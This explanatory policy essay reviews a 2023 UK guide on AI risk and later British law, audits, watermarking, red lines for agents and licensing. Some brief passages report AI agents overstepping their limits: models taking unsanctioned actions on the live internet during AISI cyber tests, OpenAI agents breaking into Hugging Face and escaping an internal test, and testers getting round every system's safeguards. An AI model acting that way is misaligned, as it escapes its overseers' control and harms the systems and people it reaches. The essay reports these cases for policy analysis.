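### Training without pooling the data

The guide recommends protecting privacy during training with techniques such as federated learning, which lets several organisations train one model without sharing their records. Suppose two hospitals want a model that detects tumours. A coordinator sends each hospital a copy of the same model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own scans and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters. The coordinator averages the changes, giving more weight to the hospital with more records, and sends out the updated model for another round.

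If one hospital has 8,000 records and the other 2,000, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Training at the larger hospital might raise one of the model's numbers by 0.30, while training at the smaller one lowers it by 0.20. The shared model's number then rises by 0.20, because 0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.20. The hospitals repeat this for every number in the model, over many rounds.

Each hospital keeps its scans, but the model changes it shares contain information about them. An attacker who sees the changes from a small batch can generate fake scans and adjust them until they produce the same changes, and researchers have recovered recognisable images this way. Encryption can hide each hospital's contribution and show the coordinator only the total. The hospitals can also add random noise so that no single patient has much effect on the result, though too much noise makes the model less accurate.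 Even with these protections, the finished model may retain some information from the scans.

A bigger difficulty is that federated learning does not address the privacy risk on the guide's own map. It helps when known organisations hold sensitive data and agree to cooperate, but not when a company has already copied people's data, as in the ChatGPT case. Those people need to know whether the company had a legal right to the text and whether they can have it removed.

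In June 2023, before the guide appeared, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published guidance on federated learning. Organisations can still choose whether to use it.

### Checks before and after release

The fifth recommendation is that government work with industry and civil society to develop requirements for impact assessments before release and monitoring afterwards. These would apply mainly to frontier AI and to sensitive uses where accidents or misuse are more likely. Monitoring is necessary because testers cannot foresee everything that millions of users will try, but it cannot replace the earlier assessment because a developer cannot take back a model that people have downloaded.

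AISI has used several kinds of test. Its staff ask a model large sets of questions to measure, for example, its knowledge of chemistry. Specialists try to get round the model's safeguards. In "uplift" studies, researchers compare how well people perform a risky task with and without the model's help. In agent tests, the model receives tools and a long assignment, such as breaking into a practice network.

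In December 2025 AISI reported that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested, although some newer systems took much longer to defeat. On 12 October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, after work with leading developers and the US government.

Developers still have to fix the weaknesses that testing finds, and a clean result does not prove that a model is safe. AISI says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Under voluntary access, the developer also still decides whether to release the model.

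AISI's tests have also had problems like those at Anthropic, Meta and Google. From 26 July 2026, models reportedly took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during AISI's cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)*. The guide's checklists would need to cover the test environment as well as the model.

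Monitoring after release has received less attention, though DWP's fairness assessment shows its value. DWP's analysts found the fraud model's problem with age by comparing real referrals with their outcomes, which they could do only once the model was in use. But the check came years after the model was introduced, too late to help anyone wrongly delayed in the meantime.

### Watermarks and authorship detection

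A watermark is a hidden signal that a developer builds into a model's output. It can be a faint pattern across a picture's pixels or a bias in a text's choice of words. In text, the software uses a secret key at each step to divide the possible next words into two halves, and nudges the model towards one of them. Readers don't notice the bias, but anyone with the key can check for it by counting how many words come from the favoured half.

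Chance alone would put about 100 words of a 200-word text in that half. If a detector finds 140, a person is very unlikely to have written the text, because fewer than 1 in 100 million unmarked texts would score that high. If someone rewrites the text and only half of the original word choices survive, the expected count falls to 120, which about 1 in 350 unmarked texts would reach. A university that treated 120 as proof of cheating would wrongly accuse about 280 of every 100,000 students who wrote their own essays. It could require a higher count, but then most rewritten AI essays would pass.

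These numbers are illustrative and real systems vary, but the trade-off applies generally. Longer texts are easier to identify than short or heavily edited ones. Image watermarks often survive light cropping and compression, but someone can weaken them by having another model redraw the picture.

Authorship detection is meant to identify AI-written text by its style, without a watermark. It is less reliable than watermarking because people can write like models and developers can make models write more like people. On 20 July 2023, two weeks before the guide recommended the technique, OpenAI withdrew its own detector because of its low accuracy.

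Janjeva and colleagues call for a coordinated approach to watermarking and suggest that the UK could fund small pilot projects. Without coordination, if each developer's watermark has its own key, a newspaper checking a photograph would have to ask every company in turn. Publishing the keys would avoid this, but would help people remove or forge the marks. The closest provision in recent UK law is in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers make AI safety regulations, particularly on illegal AI-generated content. According to Rough, ministers had not used this power by mid-October. The power is aimed at illegal material rather than at showing where ordinary content came from.

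Watermarking is therefore most useful for labelling the output of people who have no reason to hide that it is AI-generated. That would help a newsroom or a picture library, but it is a modest defence against the threat to reliable information, which is the problem watermarking is meant to address in the guide.

### How experts rated the measures

A later survey gives some evidence on whether the guide recommends the right measures. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 experts to rate 27 measures, and 76 completed the survey. The experts judged whether each measure would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, harmful discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together.

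| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work, across the four risks | Place in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and security information sharing | 70–91% | Recommendation 2 |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% | Recommendation 5 |
| Third-party audits before release | 62–87% | A lever under visibility |
| Outside review of a company's tests | 63–83% | Part of auditing |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% | Absent |

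The experts rated incident reporting and checks before release highly. Almost two-thirds also included third-party audits in their ten choices, which suggests that the guide could have given audits more prominence. The guide omits whistleblowers, which looks like a mistake because staff may know about dangers that don't appear in any official report.

Support for model reporting is weaker. The closest measure in the survey, registering large training runs before they begin, was not among the eight priorities that Uuk and colleagues listed. The survey's 27 measures did not include watermarking or privacy-preserving training.

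The sample was small and leaned towards academics and non-profits. People from industry made up 17 per cent of those invited but only 8 per cent of those who answered. The experts did not weigh costs. The researchers told them to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. The UK's pre-release testing meets none of these conditions reliably, so the high ratings are an argument for strengthening it.

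### An international panel on AI

Janjeva and colleagues suggest a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the world's governments, to improve visibility across borders. An AI equivalent would track progress and risks, and build agreement about them. Janjeva and colleagues hope that shared knowledge would also ease an arms race, because governments that could see what their rivals were doing would have less reason to assume the worst.

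The International AI Safety Report, commissioned at Bletchley, does part of this job. Like the IPCC's reports, it summarises research without recommending policies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chairs it. About 100 experts worked on the first edition, with advice from a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. A second edition followed in February 2026.

The main difference is who approves the text. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which takes years over a full cycle but makes it hard for them to disown the findings. The AI report's writers have the final say over its contents, so they can publish much faster, but no government has to accept what they write. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a separate 40-member scientific panel on AI, which has a wider mandate from governments and may come closer to the IPCC's role.

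Neither body can provide the mutual assurance described in the guide. The most important facts about frontier AI are held by companies and, increasingly, governments, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without anyone's permission. An expert panel can review only what those companies and governments publish, so it cannot tell one country what another is about to build.

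## Recommendations on enforcement and international rules

Guidance on good practice works only on companies that want to follow it. Janjeva and colleagues therefore end their list with three ways to influence companies that don't. They recommend that government invest in AI assurance, declare some uses of autonomous AI off limits, and explore licensing, registration and liability. Assurance relies mostly on commercial pressure, while licensing would need an Act of Parliament.

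### Assurance, and who checks the auditors

AI assurance resembles a financial audit. A hospital can't examine the model inside a diagnostic tool, just as a small shareholder can't examine a company's books, so both rely on an outside expert. The guide favours auditing at several levels. For the diagnostic tool, auditors would test the model for errors, check how the hospital uses the results, and ask who at the developer can stop a release. Several levels help because a well-run company can still build an inaccurate model, and even an accurate one can fail on patients unlike those in its training data.

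An audit changes behaviour only if someone acts on the result. Janjeva and colleagues suggest that the government buy only systems that have passed thorough testing. A supplier hoping for a £2 million profit from a contract would pay £100,000 for an audit, and could then show the result to private customers. Frontier developers would feel much less pressure, because the British government is a small part of their market.

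Auditors also have an incentive to be lenient, because a developer usually chooses and pays its own auditor and can pick a more lenient one next time. The guide proposes independent oversight of the industry, possibly with official accreditation of auditors. But an accrediting body needs agreed tests to judge auditors by, and the science of measuring AI systems was still immature in 2023, so the guide recommends funding it. In September 2025 ministers decided to start with a voluntary code of ethics for auditors and leave formal certification until later.

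Auditors also depend on developers for access. On 30 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about its safety work. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham wanted independent experts to check developers, perhaps from inside their laboratories. Working there would help the experts see more, but they would also need a right to publish their findings.

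### Red lines for autonomous agents

Janjeva and colleagues want government to name the parts of critical infrastructure where autonomous agents should not be used, and to explain why humans must stay in control of those parts. Their examples are the power supply and the nuclear deterrent. They also suggest that no system should take an irreversible action without direct human oversight or authorisation. They would put these rules in policy documents or codes of practice, which are quicker to write than laws but harder to enforce.

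The Ministry of Defence had already promised, in June 2022, to maintain human political control of Britain's nuclear weapons at all times. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use theirs. Neither commitment settles how far AI may shape the warnings and advice that leaders act on.

A red line is harder to draw for the power supply because it already runs on automation. Protective relays cut off a faulty line in a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to approve. The guide defines an agent as a system that generates a sequence of tasks and works through them until it reaches a goal. That definition would exclude a relay but include a chatbot that plans repairs for an engineer and can't control the grid. POST, Parliament's science office, describes agents as having a goal, authority and autonomy to act without human operators.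 Authority is the more useful test for a red line, because a system with no authority to act can do harm only through the people who follow its advice.

"Irreversible" is no easier to define. An operator can restore a disconnected power line within minutes, but that may be too late for someone on a ventilator at home. Waiting for approval can also cause permanent damage if a fault spreads in the meantime. Approval may mean little anyway, because an engineer who has to authorise 200 actions an hour has 18 seconds for each.

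A ban on all agents in critical infrastructure would also block some protective uses. The Cabinet Office said that by October 2026 pilots with frontier AI had helped to identify and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. Ministers planned to extend the work. An energy company might reasonably want an agent to search its software for flaws but have no control over supply. Red lines would therefore work better as limits on what a system may do.

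UK law contains no such list. The nearest measure is a set of amendments that ministers published in August 2026 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Martin (2026) reported in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that a senior minister could order companies in energy, water, transport, health and digital infrastructure to stop buying from a supplier or to disable its products. Ministers could do this on national security grounds without publicly naming the supplier. The power might remove a dangerous AI product from a power station, but a secret order would not give other operators the advance warning that a published red line would.

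In September, some peers went further and asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Ministers were by then exploring powers to restrict access to systems that posed serious national security risks, according to Howse (2026) in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. Any such power would work best if essential services could run without the system, since switching it off could otherwise cause the disruption ministers wanted to prevent.

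### Registration, licensing and liability

Janjeva and colleagues suggest registration as a preliminary step because a licensing regime could take many years to build. Developers would tell government what they are doing, but would not need permission first, as they would under licensing. Officials would collect basic information about who was training the most sophisticated language models and whether the models' use might break export controls or other laws. Companies handling nuclear material and laboratories handling dangerous pathogens already have to register.

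Either scheme has to specify whom it covers. The guide mentions computing power, tested capabilities, algorithm design and intended use as possible criteria. Computing power is the easiest to apply. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model multiplies its parameters by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data, and by six. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

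A developer can calculate how much computing a model's training will need before it begins, so a regulator could step in before the model exists. But if better methods halve the computing needed, the next model with the same abilities will need only 6 × 10²⁴ operations and fall below the threshold. The threshold would also exclude a small model trained on a larger one's answers, and include some large models that pose little danger.

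A capability threshold would tie licensing directly to the danger a model poses. If a model could help a novice make a pathogen, its developer would need a licence, however little computing power was used to train it. However, nobody can test a model until it is at least partly trained, and testers may overlook an ability. Government could combine this with a computing threshold, using computing power to decide who must register and test results to decide who needs a licence.

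Liability applies after harm occurs, although the prospect of paying compensation should make developers more careful beforehand. If a diagnostic tool misses a woman's cancer, she has to show that the developer was at fault and that its fault caused her injury to win a negligence claim. Proving causation may require evidence from inside a model that even its developer doesn't fully understand.

The guide's main example is the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have eased this burden with a "presumption of causality". The woman would still have had to prove that the developer broke a duty meant to protect her, for example by skipping a required test, and that the missed diagnosis harmed her. If the skipped test was reasonably likely to have affected the tool's output, the court would then have presumed that it had. The developer could have rebutted the presumption, perhaps by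 showing that the tool would have missed the tumour anyway. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

A presumption doesn't help people who are unaware that AI played a part in a decision, and contracts can shift the cost to the wrong company. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticised large developers' freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations often have less money and are less able to spot a flaw. The committee of MPs and peers wanted whoever can best prevent the harm to be responsible for it, which is close to the guide's principle of acting where a risk arises.

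### Was "explore" enough?

The guide asks government only to "explore" licensing, registration and liability. It gives no thresholds, costs or timetable.

There were good reasons for this in August 2023. AISI did not yet exist, and nobody knew which tests could separate a dangerous model from a safe one. A numerical threshold chosen then might have needed rewriting within a year or two. Licensing also favours companies that can afford lawyers and compliance staff, so a hasty scheme could have increased the concentration of power that the guide lists as a risk.

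But the guide also warned that ministers had one session of Parliament left in which to act, and a minister can explore an idea for years without acting on it. If licensing takes many years to set up, that is a reason to start early. The guide's caution is least convincing for registration, because only a few companies were training the most advanced models and the guide had already described roughly what officials should ask them. It could have recommended registration outright and left licensing for later.

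### British law since 2024

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it announced no AI bill. By June 2025, ministers were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, and did not expect to introduce it before 2026. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 again contained no AI bill, but it confirmed that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would carry over into the new session, as Osborne Clarke's *UK Regulatory Outlook May 2026* (2026) noted.

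The main argument for waiting was growth. Ministers wanted AI companies to invest in Britain and feared that early rules would put them off. The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to UK labour productivity growth over a decade. At the upper end, this would be worth up to £38 billion in extra output each year, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

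The committee, which Byrne chairs, drew the opposite conclusion from these figures. Its members argued that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that recent incidents had damaged that trust. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has told a parliamentary committee much the same about trust, according to UK Parliament's transcript. The two sides therefore disagree about whether people will trust AI without a law, and neither has shown how much a law would change adoption.

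In 2025 researchers proposed a compromise, a flexible regulator that would oversee only the most advanced AI development and enforce principles instead of detailed rules. For instance, Parliament might require developers to keep a model under control during training and let the regulator decide what that involves, revising its view over time. This would suit a fast-moving technology better than a fixed list of tests. But companies would be less certain of what they had to do, and the regulator would need staff who could challenge the developers' engineers.

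After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough and whether he was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 12 October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said that government would not rely on law alone.

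A week later ministers tabled their AI clause for the cyber bill and presented it as a way to learn from incidents. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause much more broadly. On her account, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run their own tests and penalise those that refused. The developer of a model used by an energy company or data centre could be treated as a critical supplier under the bill.

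Smith complained that ministers had tabled such a wide power at the last substantive stage for amendments, with perhaps one day for scrutiny. The bill returned to the Commons in November, and the Lords were to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter. But Parliament rarely hears from outside experts so late in a bill's passage. Much of the detail will come in secondary legislation, which MPs and peers can approve or reject but hardly ever amend. So the promised consultation will matter more than usual.

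### The limits of British jurisdiction

Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the bill covers companies that provide certain services in the UK, wherever they are based. It is harder to enforce abroad. A foreign developer with British customers has revenue to lose, but one that releases its weights for free may have no office, staff or income in the UK. Britain could tell its own power companies not to use the model, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

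Smith also warned that foreign developers might keep their best models out of Britain, which has no general-purpose AI developer of its own. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 per cent in the EU. These delays do harm, especially when defenders need the latest models to find software flaws. But the British delays happened without a law on frontier AI, so other rules or commercial choices must explain at least some of them. An increase of four percentage points, to the EU's level, would be worth accepting if stricter rules prevented a serious incident, but not otherwise.

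### Ten gaps and the guide's levers

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. The publication is the closest thing to an official check on the guide's list of levers.

| Gap identified in 2026 | Closest lever in the guide | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Red lines; model design standards | Partial |
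| Statutory access to models | Model reporting | Partial: information, but no right of access |
| Independent checks of safety claims | Third-party audits; assurance | Close |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Licensing of developers | Weak |
| Safety evidence before release | Checks before release | Close |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Incident sharing | Partial: no explicit duty |
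| Power to restrict or halt deployment | None | Missing |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Clearer warnings about open-sourcing | Weak |
| Liability and redress | Legal liability | Close |
| Protection for whistleblowers | None | Missing |

The guide anticipated most of these subjects, but often stopped short of recommending compulsory measures. Its most serious omission is the power to halt deployment. A licensing authority could refuse a licence, but Janjeva and colleagues do not explain what government should do if a model already in use turns out to be dangerous. AISI can't order a company to stop, because it is not a regulator.

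Controls on internal use were easier to overlook in 2023, when the obvious danger was releasing an unsafe model. Companies now use their own unreleased models for research and coding, and the OpenAI agents escaped during an internal test.

The MPs doubted that any single approach would be enough. Besides filling specific gaps, they suggested a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. Unlike the guide's separate levers, a general duty would cover dangers nobody had thought to list, but courts and regulators would still have to decide how much prevention is reasonable.

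### Rules between countries

Janjeva and colleagues identify six problems that national law can't solve alone. Companies often build AI in one country and deploy it in another, whose government knows little about how they made it. Because AI has so many uses, governments collect information about it in incompatible ways. Countries that import AI can do little to change a developer's incentives unless they give up its products. Criminals and terrorists can misuse AI across borders, and governments tend to exempt their own security work from the rules they agree. Finally, countries may weaken their safeguards to attract companies, which can play one government off against another. Britain has a research base that most importers lack, but it depends on American and Chinese models, so it shares many of the other importers' difficulties.

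The guide sets five criteria for a global response. It should include more than a few rich democracies, seek justice for people with little power, draw on many disciplines, narrow information gaps, and adapt as the technology changes. The guide acknowledges that these aims conflict. Bringing in more countries slows negotiations, and experts from different fields take longer to agree. Openness also has limits, since details that help a regulator understand a dangerous capability may help an attacker reproduce it. The guide is meant to start a discussion of these trade-offs and does not say which criteria should take priority.

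Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk recommends institutions that can monitor AI across borders and penalise governments that break the rules. One of its models is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most of the treaty's members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by five nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium and report violations, which may lead to UN sanctions. North Korea nevertheless announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later built a bomb.

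AI's nearest equivalents to uranium are advanced chips and the data centres that house them, which are expensive and fairly easy to find. But anyone who obtains a finished model's weights can copy them. Inspection might therefore work for large training runs but not for models already in circulation.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a weaker precedent. Its 42 members agree on which weapons and dual-use technologies to put under export controls, but each decides whether to license a sale. It has no inspectors or penalties, and China is not a member. It could help countries coordinate controls on chips, but it doesn't meet the guide's requirement that an institution be able to hold governments to account.

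### From Bletchley to the G20

The Bletchley Declaration is strongest on inclusion. China signed alongside the United States, as did Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The declaration is weaker on justice. The signatories acknowledged bias, privacy and the needs of developing countries, but their agenda concentrated on frontier AI and they promised nothing specific to people already harmed. They supported an international network of scientific research, which partly meets the call to involve many disciplines.

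The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, in whatever way suited the context. A company could therefore publish very little and still claim to comply. The governments also agreed to keep meeting, which made the declaration adaptable, but later summits showed that their consensus was fragile. In Paris in February 2025, both Britain and the United States declined to sign the final statement. Bletchley succeeded in starting talks but did very little to establish a system of enforcement.

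Britain will have another chance when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Burnham plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). It would be based on four guardrails: humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. AISI is to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

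These guardrails are more specific about incidents and outside checks than the Bletchley text, but the G20 is a narrower forum. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are not individual members, although the African Union is a member. The G20 also works by consensus and has no permanent secretariat or power to punish members, so a compact would probably be another political promise.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has asked for evidence on a more ambitious goal, a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027. A convention could bind the countries that ratified it, but treaties usually take years to negotiate, and this one would have little effect on frontier AI unless both the United States and China joined.

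Janjeva and colleagues argued that Britain would be more persuasive abroad if it tested its policies at home first. Burnham will ask other countries for rapid incident reports and independent checks on developers, although British law does not yet guarantee either. The cyber bill could partly provide both, depending on how ministers use the powers in the October clause.
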